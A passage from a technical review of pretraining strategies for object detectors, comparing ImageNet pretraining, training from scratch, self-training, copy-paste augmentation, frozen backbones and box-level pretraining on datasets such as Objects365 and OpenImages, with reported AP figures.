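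This explains why the advantage of pretraining would shrink to zero, but not why it would become a disadvantage. Zoph and colleagues suggest that features good for ImageNet may discard positional information needed for COCO. Their results don't establish this, because they report only overall AP, which doesn't show whether the boxes fit less tightly. They also tested a ResNet-50 backbone pretrained with SimCLR, a self-supervised method. It scored 40.4 AP, the same as with ImageNet labels and 0.7 below training from scratch, so class labels are probably not the cause. Another possibility is that fine-tuning leaves the weights too close to their pretrained values, whatever the pretraining task was.

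The 1 AP drop with pretraining is probably real. The runs were not repeated with different seeds, but 1 AP is several times larger than the usual variation between runs of other COCO detectors. Facebook AI's 2021 follow-up, which also used strong random resizing, found that pretraining scored 0.7 AP lower than training from scratch.

Comparing models trained with different recipes can make the accuracy loss from pretraining look much larger. *Label-Free Synthetic Pretraining of Object Detectors* (2022) cites baselines of 47.4 AP for Mask R-CNN trained from scratch and 41.9 AP with ImageNet pretraining. The first figure comes from Facebook AI's long, heavily augmented recipe. With that recipe, the pretrained model scored only 0.7 AP lower, so most of the 5.5-point gap comes from the difference in recipes.

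### Less data with strong augmentation

Zoph and colleagues also varied the amount of COCO data at level 4. They added a third set of starting weights, trained with the Noisy Student method on ImageNet and 300 million unlabelled images. These weights gave 86.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 84.5% for the standard ones.

| Starting weights | 20% of COCO | 50% of COCO | 100% of COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
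| Random | 30.7 | 39.6 | 44.3 |
| ImageNet | 33.3 | 38.8 | 43.3 |
| Noisy Student | 35.9 | 39.9 | 43.8 |

Weights from a better classifier help most when labels are scarce. With 20% of the COCO labels, ImageNet weights add 2.6 AP over random weights, and the Noisy Student weights, which come from the better classifier, add 5.2. With all the labels, both reduce AP.

The crossover for standard ImageNet weights lies between 20% and 50% of COCO, or roughly 24,000 to 59,000 images, whereas He and colleagues found a tie with only 10,000. Stronger augmentation should have moved the crossover to a smaller dataset, so something else must have moved it the other way. This may be because a larger backbone needs more labels to learn from scratch. The training settings may also matter. Zoph and colleagues chose the training length for each data size but kept the same learning rate and weight decay, and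 He and colleagues had found that the full-data settings caused overfitting on a smaller part of COCO.

Pretraining still saved a lot of time. With 20% of COCO, the pretrained detector peaked after 5,625 iterations, while the one trained from scratch took 45,000. Across the experiments, the speedup ranged from 1.3 to 8 times. Speed is probably one reason pretraining remains common. *Le-DETR* (2026) notes that leading real-time detectors in the DETR family, which use transformers, still rely on backbones pretrained on four million unlabelled images and then on ImageNet.

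### Self-training

Pretraining is not the only way to use ImageNet photographs for detection. In self-training, a detector produces boxes for unlabelled images, and a new detector learns from them. Zoph and colleagues did this in three steps:

1. They trained a detector, called the teacher, on COCO's human-made boxes.
2. They ran the teacher on ImageNet photographs, ignoring the ImageNet class labels, and kept the boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5. These are called pseudo-labels.
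3. They trained a second detector, called the student, on both datasets at once. Half the images in each batch came from COCO and half from ImageNet.

The student started from the teacher's weights to save time. Starting from random weights gave similar scores but took more than twice as long on average.

The two kinds of labels can produce losses of very different sizes, which made training unstable. Zoph and colleagues therefore combined them as

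L = [L_h + α (m_h / m_p) L_p] / (1 + α)

where L_h is the loss on human labels, L_p is the loss on pseudo-labels, and m_h and m_p are their running averages. The ratio m_h / m_p puts the two losses on the same scale. Dividing by 1 + α keeps the total about the same size whatever value of α they chose. With α = 3, pseudo-labels count three times as much as human ones. For the detectors trained without ImageNet weights at level 4, the best α was 3 with 20% of COCO and 0.5 with all of it, so pseudo-labels deserved less weight when there were more human labels.

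| Level 4 augmentation | 20% of COCO | 50% of COCO | 100% of COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 30.7 | 39.6 | 44.3 |
| From scratch, then self-training | 34.1 | 41.4 | 45.6 |
| ImageNet-pretrained, then self-training | 36.0 | 40.5 | 44.6 |

Pretraining on ImageNet lowered the detector's accuracy by 1.0 AP, but self-training on the same images raised it by 1.3 AP. With 20% of COCO, self-training raised it by 3.4 AP. Self-training also improved pretrained detectors at every data size, so the two methods can be combined when labels are scarce.

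The likely reason is that self-training removes the task gap. An ImageNet label for a photograph might be "tabby cat", while the teacher gives a box for the cat and perhaps another for the sofa, so the student practises the task it will have to do. The boxes contain mistakes, but the student also trains on COCO's human labels throughout, which limits their effect. The student beats its teacher, probably because it has to find the same boxes in heavily distorted images and because errors that vary from photograph to photograph partly cancel out.

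Zoph and colleagues also trained one network on ImageNet classification and COCO detection at the same time. With 20% of COCO and starting from random weights, this joint training reached 33.6 AP, slightly above the 33.3 for pretraining and 0.5 below self-training. It used only 19 epochs of ImageNet, compared with 350 for the pretrained weights. Class labels therefore helped almost as much as pseudo-labels when the network learned from them alongside the boxes. A test on full COCO, where pretraining hurts, would be more revealing, but they tried joint training only on the 20% subset.

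*Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) compared joint training with pretraining followed by fine-tuning, using self-supervised methods in place of class labels. With SimCLR and all of COCO's labels, joint training reached an AP of 44.9 and pretraining followed by fine-tuning reached 45.0, but joint training took 22% less time.

### Segmentation with 1,464 images

Pretraining helps far more on a very small dataset. Zoph and colleagues trained an EfficientNet-B7 network for semantic segmentation on 1,464 VOC images. They measured mean IoU, which is the overlap between predicted and true pixels for each class, averaged over the classes.

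| Starting weights | Level 1 augmentation | Level 4 augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 28.4 | 41.5 |
| ImageNet | 80.2 | 81.4 |
| Noisy Student | 83.9 | 85.2 |

Strong augmentation added 13.1 points when training from scratch but only 1.2 with ImageNet weights, the same pattern as on COCO. Training from scratch still scored 40 points lower. Too little training is unlikely to explain this gap, because 40,000 iterations with batches of 256 make about 7,000 passes through the dataset. Pretraining was close to indispensable even though the task depends on location. Much of the gain probably came from better recognition, which per-pixel scores mostly measure.

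Self-training raised the best score in the table from 85.2 to 86.7. The extra images came from an additional VOC set of about 9,000, which already had less careful human outlines. At level 4, adding the images with those outlines lowered the score by 0.4 points, while adding them with the teacher's pseudo-labels raised it by 1.5. More labels don't necessarily help if they are less accurate than a good teacher's pseudo-labels.

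### Copying and pasting objects

Augmentation can also use the location labels. *Simple Copy-Paste is a Strong Data Augmentation Method for Instance Segmentation* (Ghiasi, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to create new training images by copying labelled objects from one photograph to another. The program flips and resizes both photographs at random, cuts a random selection of objects out of one along their outlines, and pastes them onto the other. It then deletes the labels of objects that are now completely hidden and corrects the boxes and masks of those that are partly covered.

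Earlier methods tried to choose plausible places for the pasted objects, but Ghiasi and colleagues found that random pasting worked well, even though it can produce absurd images, such as a giraffe among footballers of the wrong size. Each object keeps an exact box and mask wherever it is pasted, so the detector trains on many new combinations of objects, backgrounds and positions without new human labels.

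The copy-paste augmentation experiments used Mask R-CNN with an EfficientNet-B7 backbone, starting from random weights. With 10% of COCO, copy-paste added 6.9 box AP on top of ordinary resizing and 4.8 on top of resizing over a much wider range, from 0.1 to 2 times the original size. With all of COCO, it added 1.5 box AP on top of the wider resizing. A detector trained with copy-paste on 75% of COCO roughly matched one trained without it on the full dataset.

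Copy-paste augmentation helped most with rare categories. On LVIS, a dataset with 1,203 categories, it raised the mask AP of the largest model tested by 6.1 points for rare categories and by 2.1 for frequent ones.

These results show that augmentation can replace some labels. It is less clear whether augmentation can also replace pretraining when the dataset is small, because Ghiasi and colleagues compared random and ImageNet weights on all of COCO but not on 10% of it. In that comparison, which used a ResNet-50 backbone, copy-paste improved both detectors, and the one that started from random weights did best. But training from scratch took 576 epochs with copy-paste and wide resizing, compared with 96 for ordinary resizing alone.

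Copy-paste also works alongside self-training. Each method alone raised AP from 48.5 to 50.0, and together they reached 51.4.

Generated images are another form of augmentation. *Do Generative Metrics Predict YOLO Performance?* (2026) reports that synthetic traffic-sign images raised the AP of a YOLOv11 detector trained from scratch by 1.3 points, averaged over three seeds, but made no difference to a version pretrained on COCO. The pretrained detector already scored 99.5 without the extra images and had almost no room to improve, so this result may not reflect the same trade-off between augmentation and pretraining.

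### Why no image count carries over

The number of images needed to train from scratch depends on the dataset and the detector. In the 2018 result, 10,000 COCO images were enough, but 15,000 VOC images are too few because they contain fewer objects and categories. An EfficientNet-B7 RetinaNet trained on about 24,000 COCO images still gained from pretraining, while SSD needed no pretraining on VOC once it had suitable normalization.

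Model size can also shift the crossover. In *Infrared Object Detection with Ultra Small ConvNets* (2025), several small pretrained backbones reached their best AP50 with about half of the available colour images, while the same backbones trained from scratch needed all of them to come close. On test data unlike the training data, training from scratch was competitive only for the very smallest networks. In fields such as medical imaging, small datasets also come with a domain gap, so a threshold from COCO is even less useful.

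Measuring the trend on the target dataset is more reliable. An engineer can train with and without pretraining on a quarter, half and all of the labelled images, using the augmentation planned for the final system and continuing each run until it stops improving. If the performance gap shrinks quickly as the data grows, collecting more labels may remove the need for pretraining. If a gap remains and the training loss from scratch is still high, the network may need longer training or better normalization. If that loss is as low as with pretraining, longer training is unlikely to help, and the options are more labels, stronger augmentation or pretrained weights.

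## Freezing the pretrained backbone instead of fine-tuning it

In the detector comparisons so far, researchers fine-tuned the pretrained backbone, so its weights changed during detector training. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that this hides the value of pretraining. They argue that features learned from a large classification dataset are better for detection than anything a network can learn from COCO, but that long fine-tuning degrades them. On this view, He and colleagues found no lasting benefit from pretraining because their long training schedules had degraded those features.

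Freezing the backbone keeps its ImageNet features from drifting during training. If the drift explanation is right, a detector with a frozen pretrained backbone should outperform both one with a fine-tuned backbone and one trained from scratch.

### Three ways to treat the backbone

Vasconcelos and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN detectors on COCO for 600 epochs, about eight times as long as the 6× schedule, with strong random resizing. They pretrained the ResNet backbones on either ImageNet or JFT-300M, which has 300 million images in 18,291 classes and about 20% of its labels wrong. They used the same settings whether they froze the backbone or fine-tuned it.

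They also varied the parts after the backbone. The simplest version had a plain FPN. The next had NAS-FPN, a larger pyramid that passes information between the coarse and fine grids many times, along connections that an automatic search selected. The largest added cascade heads, which refine each box in extra stages. The table shows AP with a ResNet-101 backbone.

| Parts after the backbone | From scratch | ImageNet, fine-tuned | ImageNet, frozen | JFT, fine-tuned | JFT, frozen |
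|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPN | 48.4 | 48.6 | 42.1 | 48.7 | 43.1 |
| NAS-FPN | 47.2 | 49.0 | 49.1 | 49.1 | 50.1 |
| NAS-FPN and cascade | 50.4 | 51.1 | 51.8 | 51.1 | 52.8 |

With a plain FPN, freezing the ImageNet backbone lowers AP by 6.5. Using NAS-FPN instead removes that loss. With both NAS-FPN and cascade heads, the frozen detector scores 0.7 AP higher than the fine-tuned one and 1.4 AP higher than the one trained from scratch.

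With fine-tuning, pretraining on JFT's 300 million images adds at most 0.1 AP over pretraining on ImageNet, but with a frozen backbone it adds 1.0 AP in every row of the table. Fine-tuning evidently loses something useful in the JFT features that freezing preserves.

Freezing also helped a much stronger detector that used an EfficientNet-B7 backbone and copy-paste augmentation. Its box AP on COCO rose from 55.9 to 57.0 and its mask AP from 47.2 to 48.7.

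### Why the layers after the backbone matter

To draw a tight box around a cat, a detector has to combine the backbone's coarse grids, which best represent what is in the image, with its finer ones. Fine-tuning can change the backbone's layers to make this easier. If the backbone is frozen, only the layers after it can learn to combine the grids, and a plain FPN has few of those layers.

The scores at different thresholds fit this account. With a plain FPN, freezing lowered AP50 from 70.5 to 65.3, or about 7%. If the score had fallen by the same proportion at every threshold, AP would have dropped by 3.6 points, but it dropped by 6.5. The frozen detector therefore lost proportionally more at the strict thresholds, where placement matters most. With NAS-FPN and cascade heads, freezing raised AP and AP50 by similar proportions, so there is no sign that the boxes became looser.

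Vasconcelos and colleagues describe what was missing as capacity, but they acknowledge that capacity alone doesn't fully explain the result. Cascade heads add about 30 million trainable weights, compared with about 19 million for NAS-FPN, yet a frozen detector with cascade heads and a plain FPN still trailed by 5.5 AP after 72 epochs of training. Doubling the number of channels in the detection parts raised the frozen score from 40.9 to 42.9, still almost 5 points behind.

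In *Could Giant Pretrained Image Models Extract Universal Representations?*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2022) independently found the same pattern. Their Mask R-CNN detector used SwinV2-B, a transformer backbone pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. BiFPN, like NAS-FPN, mixes the grids repeatedly.

| Parts after the backbone | Frozen | Fine-tuned | Cost of freezing |
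|---|---|---|---|
| FPN | 45.0 | 51.9 | 6.9 |
| FPN with four extra blocks | 49.5 | 52.1 | 2.6 |
| FPN and cascade | 49.0 | 54.5 | 5.5 |
| BiFPN | 51.9 | 52.3 | 0.4 |
| BiFPN and cascade | 53.8 | 54.3 | 0.5 |

Lin and colleagues measured how similar the features were from one layer to the next to see why BiFPN closes the gap and cascade heads don't. Every cascade stage crops its features from the same pyramid, and the features inside the stages were nearly identical. BiFPN's blocks run one after another, so each can build on the previous one's changes, and the features do change from block to block. The useful capacity seems to be in layers that process the whole image before the detector crops out candidate regions.

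A pathology experiment weakly supports the same conclusion. *Beyond Classification* (Banerjee et al., 2026) attached three kinds of detector to a frozen ResNet-50 to find dividing cells. Deformable DETR, which mixes the grids with several transformer layers, scored 0.75 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet both scored about 0.72, but the confidence intervals overlap.

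### Rare classes

Freezing might help most with classes that have few labelled examples, because a detector can't learn good features for them from its own training data. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this on LVIS, where each rare class appears in at most ten training images. They trained EfficientNet-B7 detectors in two stages. The second stage retrained only the last classification layer, with a loss that gives rare classes more weight. The table shows how much freezing added to box AP.

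| Training | Rare | Common | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage, no copy-paste | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Both stages, no copy-paste | 1.2 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| First stage, copy-paste | 2.9 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Both stages, copy-paste | 1.7 | 2.1 | 0.7 |

Freezing helped in every comparison, but rare classes gained the most only in the first stage with copy-paste. Without copy-paste, they gained almost nothing in that stage. Good features are probably not enough when the rest of the detector is trained on so few examples of a class. A safer conclusion is that freezing helps classes with few or a moderate number of examples more than it helps frequent ones.

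The gains also depended on object size. With copy-paste and both stages, freezing added 2.3 AP on large objects but only 0.6 on small ones, where a few pixels of error matter most. This suggests the frozen features mainly improve recognition.

### Does long fine-tuning damage the features?

Freezing the backbone can outperform fine-tuning it even if the drift explanation is wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues cautiously write that the similar performance of fine-tuning and training from scratch "could simply be" a consequence of drift. Their evidence consists of detection scores, not measurements of how far the weights moved.

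One of the paper's comparisons also changes two things at once, the length of training and whether the backbone is frozen. JFT beats ImageNet by 1.2 AP on a short schedule with frozen backbones and by only 0.1 on a long one with fine-tuned backbones, so longer training alone may not explain the smaller lead. With the same NAS-FPN detector fine-tuned in both cases, JFT's lead was 0.3 AP after 72 epochs and 0.1 after 600. If drift erased the advantage, it did so mostly within the first 72 epochs, which is already as long as the 6× schedule.

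Other results fit the explanation better. With NAS-FPN and cascade heads, the fine-tuned ImageNet detector scored 51.1 after both 72 and 600 epochs, while the one with a frozen backbone rose from 50.8 to 51.8. Freezing therefore helped only with the longer training, as one would expect if the fine-tuned weights were slowly getting worse in some respect.

Overfitting would produce the same pattern. Fine-tuning this detector adjusts 132.9 million weights, while freezing the backbone leaves only 71.3 million to adjust. Lin and colleagues' experiments with less data support this explanation. With 1% of COCO, or about 1,200 images, their best frozen detector scored 32.1 AP, compared with 27.5 for their best fine-tuned one. Adding BiFPN layers generally helped the frozen detector but slightly hurt the fine-tuned one. With 10% of COCO, the best scores were 45.0 and 42.3. On the full dataset, frozen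 and fine-tuned versions of the larger SwinV2-L tied at 53.0. The advantage of freezing shrank as the amount of labeled data grew, as we would expect if freezing helps by reducing overfitting.

Drift also doesn't easily explain why Zoph and colleagues' fine-tuned detector scored 1 AP lower than one trained from scratch. Moving away from good features might cancel their benefit, but it shouldn't make a network worse than one that started from random weights.

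The original ImageNet features aren't ideal for detection, and some adaptation helps as long as it doesn't overwrite the pretrained weights. When Vasconcelos and colleagues added residual adapters, small trainable layers inside the frozen backbone, the best ImageNet-pretrained detector improved from 51.8 to 53.0 AP.

### What changes in the 2018 finding

Vasconcelos and colleagues reproduced the tie with the plain FPN detector, their closest match to the one He and colleagues used, scoring 48.4 AP from scratch and 48.6 after fine-tuning. Their other results are consistent with the 2018 finding but limit it to fine-tuned backbones. With a better pyramid, a detector can gain 1 to 2 AP by using frozen ImageNet features instead of training from random weights.

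That lead over training from scratch may be somewhat inflated. Replacing FPN with the larger NAS-FPN lowered the from-scratch score from 48.4 to 47.2, which suggests the settings didn't suit training from random weights. Vasconcelos and colleagues had reduced the batch size from 256 to 64 to save resources, and they don't report tuning the settings separately for training from scratch.

None of the comparisons equalises both trainable weights and computation. Within each row of the first table, all detectors have the same architecture and number of epochs, but the frozen ones train fewer weights. They also need less computation per image during training, because the program doesn't calculate updates for the backbone. The frozen detector with the largest head therefore won on COCO with fewer trained weights and less computation, which makes its lead more impressive as a practical result. Comparing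 rows is less fair. A frozen backbone with NAS-FPN and cascade heads trains 71.3 million weights and scores 51.8, while a fully trained plain FPN detector trains 83.5 million and scores 48.6, but the first detector is much larger overall and slower to run. None of these figures includes the computation used for pretraining on 300 million images.

### Frozen backbones in recent detectors

The strongest recent case for freezing comes from *DINOv3* (2025), which introduced a self-supervised backbone with 7 billion weights. *DINOv3* froze the backbone and trained a DETR-style detector with 100 million weights on top, first on Objects365, a larger dataset with labelled boxes, and then on COCO. All the competitors in its comparison had fine-tuned backbones, and the closest was PEspatial, from *Perception Encoder* (2025).

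| Backbone | Weights trained for detection | COCO AP | COCO AP, several test sizes | COCO-O AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, frozen | 100 million | 65.6 | 66.1 | 66.4 |
| PEspatial | 2 billion | 65.3 | 66.0 | 64.0 |
| EVA-02 with Co-DETR | 300 million | 65.4 | 65.9 | 63.7 |
| InternImage-G | 6 billion | 65.1 | 65.3 | not tested |

The frozen detector's lead on COCO is too small to mean much. On COCO-O, which shows the same classes in six unusual kinds of image, it leads by 2.4 points. Freezing may have helped by preserving general features, but the lead could also come from model size, since DINOv3 is more than three times the size of PEspatial and over twenty times the size of EVA-02. A frozen backbone can reach the top scores, but without a fine-tuned DINOv3 in the comparison, we can't tell whether freezing is better than fine-tuning.

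*DINOv3* describes this detector as the first competitive one with a frozen backbone, to its developers' knowledge. Whether it was first depends on what counts as competitive, because Lin and colleagues had already reached 60.0 AP on COCO's hidden test images in 2022 with a frozen 3-billion-weight SwinV2 trained on image labels.

Smaller DINOv3 backbones can do badly when frozen. Guo, Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Guided Feature Fusion of Visual Foundation Models for Segmentation Tasks*, attached the same Mask2Former decoder to several backbones and trained them to outline objects in Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. A base-size DINOv3 scored 24.3 AP frozen and 35.6 fine-tuned. Freezing hurt most on people (12.4 versus 30.4) and much less on buses (49.3 versus 60.5). People have a lot of outline for their area, so this looks like a problem with edges. SAM2, whose pretraining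 task was outlining objects, did better frozen (35.8) than fine-tuned (33.6). Freezing seems to work best when the backbone has already learned the kind of location information the task needs.

For the same reason, the best backbone to fine-tune may not be the best one to freeze. In Lin and colleagues' tests with a plain FPN, a backbone pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images had the highest fine-tuned score, 52.9 AP, and the lowest frozen score, 34.1. The ranking also reversed on the aircraft outlines in *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection*, where supervised ImageNet features did worse than the DINOv3 imitator after fine-tuning but better when frozen.

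Many current systems use something between freezing and full fine-tuning. The largest detector in *Real-Time Object Detection Meets DINOv3* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) updates its DINOv3 backbone with a learning rate 500 times smaller than the rest of the network's, and reaches 57.8 AP on COCO. It gained 1.7 AP over its predecessor on large objects and 0.4 on small ones, much like the uneven gains from freezing on LVIS. However, the new version also changed the decoder and augmentation.

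Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025), in *RF-DETR*, likewise lowered the learning rate to preserve what DINOv2, the previous model in the series, had learned. Their largest model reached 60.1 AP, which no real-time detector had done before. Switching to DINOv2 from another pretrained backbone added 2.0 AP, but they did not compare lower and ordinary learning rates for training DINOv2, so the benefit of preserving its features remains an assumption.

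*ViCo3D* (2026) tests this more directly in a system that locates objects in 3D from laser scans and uses DINOv2 as a secondary source of features. Adapting the top 4 of DINOv2's 12 blocks worked better than freezing all 12, and the gain was largest at the strictest overlap threshold. Adapting all 12 made the scores significantly worse.

Another option is to keep a frozen backbone alongside a trained one. *Frozen-DETR* (2024) takes features from a frozen CLIP model, which was pretrained to match images with captions, and adds them to detectors with a trainable ResNet-50. It reports gains of 2.7 to 4.0 AP on COCO. Guo and colleagues combined a fine-tuned DINOv3 with a frozen SAM2 and raised mask AP on COCO from 46.0 to 47.3. The gain was 2.1 points at an IoU threshold of 0.75 and 0.9 points at 0.5, so the frozen features probably improved the outlines more than the recognition.

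## Pretraining on labelled boxes instead of image labels

SAM2's good results as a frozen backbone suggest closing the task gap directly, by pretraining on detection instead of classification. If He and colleagues were right that the task gap explains the lack of benefit at strict thresholds, pretraining on boxes should help most at those thresholds, where boxes must be tight, and less at loose ones. It might not help classification at all.

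A fair test needs a detection dataset about as large as ImageNet. COCO has about a tenth as many images, so a poor result could be due to its small size. Two larger collections made the test possible. Version 4 of OpenImages has 1.74 million training photographs with 14.6 million labelled boxes in 500 classes. The full release of Objects365 has about 2 million photographs and 30 million boxes in 365 classes, according to documentation from Ultralytics, a company that develops detectors.

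### Tighter boxes on a small dataset

Li, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *An Analysis of Pre-Training on Object Detection*, started every network from ImageNet classification weights. They trained some of the networks further as detectors, each on one of three datasets with labelled boxes, then fine-tuned all the networks for detection on PASCAL VOC. The detector was SNIPER with a ResNet-101 backbone. Before fine-tuning, they reset the detection head to random weights, so the benefit of pretraining on boxes had to come from the other layers, mainly the backbone.

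| Last pretraining dataset | Labelled boxes | VOC mAP at IoU 0.5 | VOC mAP at IoU 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, class labels only | none | 84.6 | 76.3 |
| ImageNet photographs with boxes | 1.06 million | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| COCO | 0.89 million | 86.8 | 80.7 |
| OpenImages | 14.6 million | 86.8 | 81.1 |

Extra pretraining on OpenImages boxes raised the score by 2.2 points from 84.6 at the loose threshold of 0.5, and by 4.8 points from 76.3 at the strict threshold of 0.7. If the score had risen by the same proportion at both, the gain at 0.7 would have been only 2.0 points. The lower score also had more room to improve, but this doesn't account for the difference, because the extra pretraining closed 20% of the gap to 100 at 0.7 and only 14% at 0.5.

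Li and colleagues also compare their 81.1 with the 73.5 of Deformable ConvNets v2, a different detector pretrained on ImageNet. Because the detectors differ, the 7.6-point gap exaggerates the effect of pretraining on boxes, and the 76.3 in the table is the right baseline.

The second row comes closest to changing only the labels, though its version of ImageNet has 3,130 classes instead of 1,000. Its photographs mostly show one large object, and the boxes still gave a gain of 3.7 points at 0.7, so most of the benefit doesn't seem to require cluttered scenes. The number of boxes mattered little. OpenImages has 16 times as many as COCO, but its lead at 0.7 was only 0.4 points.

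The experiment has two weaknesses. The networks pretrained on boxes had more training in total, and Li and colleagues did not give another network the same amount of extra training on class labels. Fine-tuning also lasted only seven epochs. A network that has never predicted a box might need longer than that to learn precise placement, so part of the gain may shrink with longer fine-tuning.

On COCO, which has far more boxes to learn from, OpenImages pretraining helped less, but the gain was still larger at the strict threshold. It added 0.7 points to an AP50 of 67.5 and 1.4 points to an AP75 of 52.2.

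### Segmentation improves and classification gets worse

Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same kinds of backbone for semantic segmentation on VOC. Mean IoU was 75.7 after pretraining on ImageNet class labels, 78.3 after ImageNet boxes and 78.6 after OpenImages boxes.

When Li and colleagues scored the pixels near object outlines separately from the rest, the network pretrained on boxes led by a similar amount in both groups, so these gains don't come from sharper edges. Scores rose 7.5 points for sheep and 6.5 for cows, but not at all for potted plants. In the example images, the network pretrained on class labels often mislabelled part of an animal, while the one pretrained on boxes covered the whole animal. This fits the missing regions in Zhao and colleagues' reconstructions. The networks seem to have learned roughly what a box shows, which is how far an object extends but not the shape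 of its outline.

On image classification, the ranking reversed:

| Accuracy (%) | Fine-tuned, class labels | Fine-tuned, OpenImages boxes | Frozen, class labels | Frozen, OpenImages boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 86.3 | 82.2 | 84.7 | 76.7 |
| SUN-397 (scenes) | 61.5 | 59.5 | 57.3 | 51.1 |
| Oxford flowers | 95.0 | 92.6 | 87.4 | 83.1 |

The networks pretrained on boxes had started from ImageNet weights, so detection training must have weakened features useful for classifying images. The smaller number of classes in OpenImages is probably not the main reason. The version of ImageNet with boxes has 3,130 classes, and pretraining on it gave 82.3% on Caltech-256, almost the same as pretraining on OpenImages did.

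Li and colleagues also slid a blank 60 by 60 pixel square over test photographs. When it covered a dog's head, the ImageNet classifier's confidence in the right class fell to nearly zero. The network pretrained on boxes was much less sensitive to the square's position, apparently because it relied on the whole dog. The task gap therefore exists in both directions, and pretraining on boxes is not simply better than ImageNet pretraining.

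### When OpenImages boxes don't help

The small gain on COCO conflicts with another result from the same year. According to Zoph and colleagues, *Objects365* (Shao et al., 2019) found that detection pretraining on OpenImages lowered performance on COCO, even though both datasets have labelled boxes.

Pretraining on Objects365 clearly helped. After 90,000 iterations on COCO, a detector pretrained on Objects365 scored 42.0 AP, compared with 36.4 for one pretrained on ImageNet. A comparison detector without Objects365 pretraining reached 39.3 after 540,000 iterations, so training six times as long closed about half of the 5.6-point gap and left 2.7 points.

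Size is unlikely to explain why one large box dataset helps and another does harm. OpenImages has many times more boxes than COCO, and in the VOC experiment a sixteenfold difference in boxes hardly mattered.

Label quality is a better candidate. OpenImages annotators drew boxes only for classes already confirmed as present in a photograph, so some objects have no box. If a detector correctly finds an unlabelled cup, training counts the cup as a false alarm and teaches the network to ignore it. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, give some evidence that missing boxes hurt detection. While training a detector to find objects named in a text prompt, they noticed that many objects in their training data, Objects365 and two smaller datasets, had no boxes. They ran an already trained detector over the images and added its confident predictions, except those that overlapped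 an existing box with an IoU of 0.5 or more. With the added boxes, AP on LVIS rose from 28.8 to 29.9.

The categories also differ. Objects365 largely covers COCO's everyday objects, while OpenImages has separate classes for man, woman, boy and girl, which COCO groups as "person". Learning distinctions that the target task ignores could waste some of the network's capacity, though it's hard to see why this alone would make pretraining harmful.

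Neither explanation accounts for the small gain that Li and colleagues measured with OpenImages on the same target, though they used a different detector and training recipe. No experiment has held the detector fixed while varying how complete the boxes are and how much the categories overlap, so the disagreement is unresolved.

### Better boxes or better class labels?

A 2023 experiment separated the two parts of a detection label, the box and the class name. At the time, researchers were trying to pretrain the transformer layers of DETR detectors without human labels. One method, DETReg, took its boxes from Selective Search, an older algorithm that groups similar neighbouring pixels into regions. Instead of predicting class names, the detector learned to reproduce another network's features for each region.

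Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting DETR Pre-training for Object Detection*, replaced these targets one at a time but kept the same Objects365 photographs. Their detector was a strong DETR variant with a ResNet-50 backbone. They froze the backbone, which already had self-supervised ImageNet weights, and pretrained only the transformer layers. They then fine-tuned the whole detector on COCO or VOC. So even the baseline had a pretrained backbone, although the paper describes it as trained from scratch.

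| Source of boxes | Class information | COCO AP50 | COCO AP75 | VOC AP50 | VOC AP75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detection pretraining | none | 67.5 | 54.1 | 82.4 | 70.0 |
| Selective Search | region features | 66.5 | 53.6 | 84.7 | 74.1 |
| Detector trained on COCO | region features | 69.6 | 56.7 | 87.0 | 79.1 |
| Detector trained on COCO | predicted classes | 70.9 | 57.6 | 87.9 | 79.7 |
| Human annotators | human labels | 71.5 | 58.1 | 88.0 | 80.7 |

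Better boxes made the largest difference. Replacing Selective Search's boxes with a trained detector's raised COCO AP from 49.2 to 52.0. Also using that detector's predicted classes added 0.8, and human labels added another 0.4. Measured against the human boxes in Objects365, Selective Search scored 0.5 AP, while the trained detectors that Ma and colleagues tried scored 28.4 and 30.7.

The comparison doesn't completely separate the effect of the boxes from the effect of the categories. A detector trained on COCO draws boxes around the kinds of object labelled in COCO, so its boxes were both more accurate and better matched to the target task.

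With human labels, pretraining added 10.7 points at the strict threshold on VOC and 5.6 at the loose one. On COCO it added 4.0 at both. Li and colleagues had also found that the gains favoured tight boxes much more strongly on VOC. This is probably because COCO has enough boxes of its own to teach precise placement, so the extra ones improve recognition about as much as placement.

Ma and colleagues also tested which pretrained layers mattered, using the version with predicted boxes and classes. Keeping only the pretrained encoder, which processes features from the whole image, gave 51.8 AP. Keeping only the decoder, which turns those features into individual objects, gave 50.2, and keeping both gave 52.8. This agrees with the experiments on frozen backbones, where the layers that processed the whole image mattered most.

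These detectors trained on COCO for only 12 epochs. The benefit was smaller with a larger backbone and more training. Ma and colleagues reached 59.3 AP after 24 epochs with Objects365 photographs and predicted labels, compared with 57.9 after 36 epochs without them.

### Objects365 in detectors from 2026

Pretraining on Objects365 is now a common step in building fast detectors. Jocher and colleagues train every size of YOLO26 on it for 150 epochs, then on COCO for 40 to 245 epochs, with the longest schedule for the smallest model.

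Objects365 pretraining helps YOLO26 only slightly. In a test that added one improvement at a time to the small model, it raised COCO AP from 47.6 to 48.0, or from 47.1 to 47.4 with the output that needs no separate step to remove duplicate boxes. The hyperparameter search that followed raised AP by more. Jocher and colleagues don't report the gain from pretraining at separate IoU thresholds.

*GTR* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. GTR replaces the attention layers of a standard transformer backbone with a more efficient recurrent design and adds a DETR-style decoder. The full recipe trains for 36 epochs on Objects365 and then 30 on COCO. Feng and colleagues also trained each model size without the Objects365 stage. Including it gave the following gains.

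| Model size | AP | AP50 | AP75 | AP, small objects | AP, large objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | +2.9 | +2.6 | +3.6 | +5.3 | 0.0 |
| M | +3.3 | +2.8 | +3.9 | +5.8 | +1.0 |
| L | +3.4 | +3.1 | +4.0 | +5.6 | +1.2 |
| X | +3.2 | +2.8 | +3.6 | +4.8 | +1.5 |

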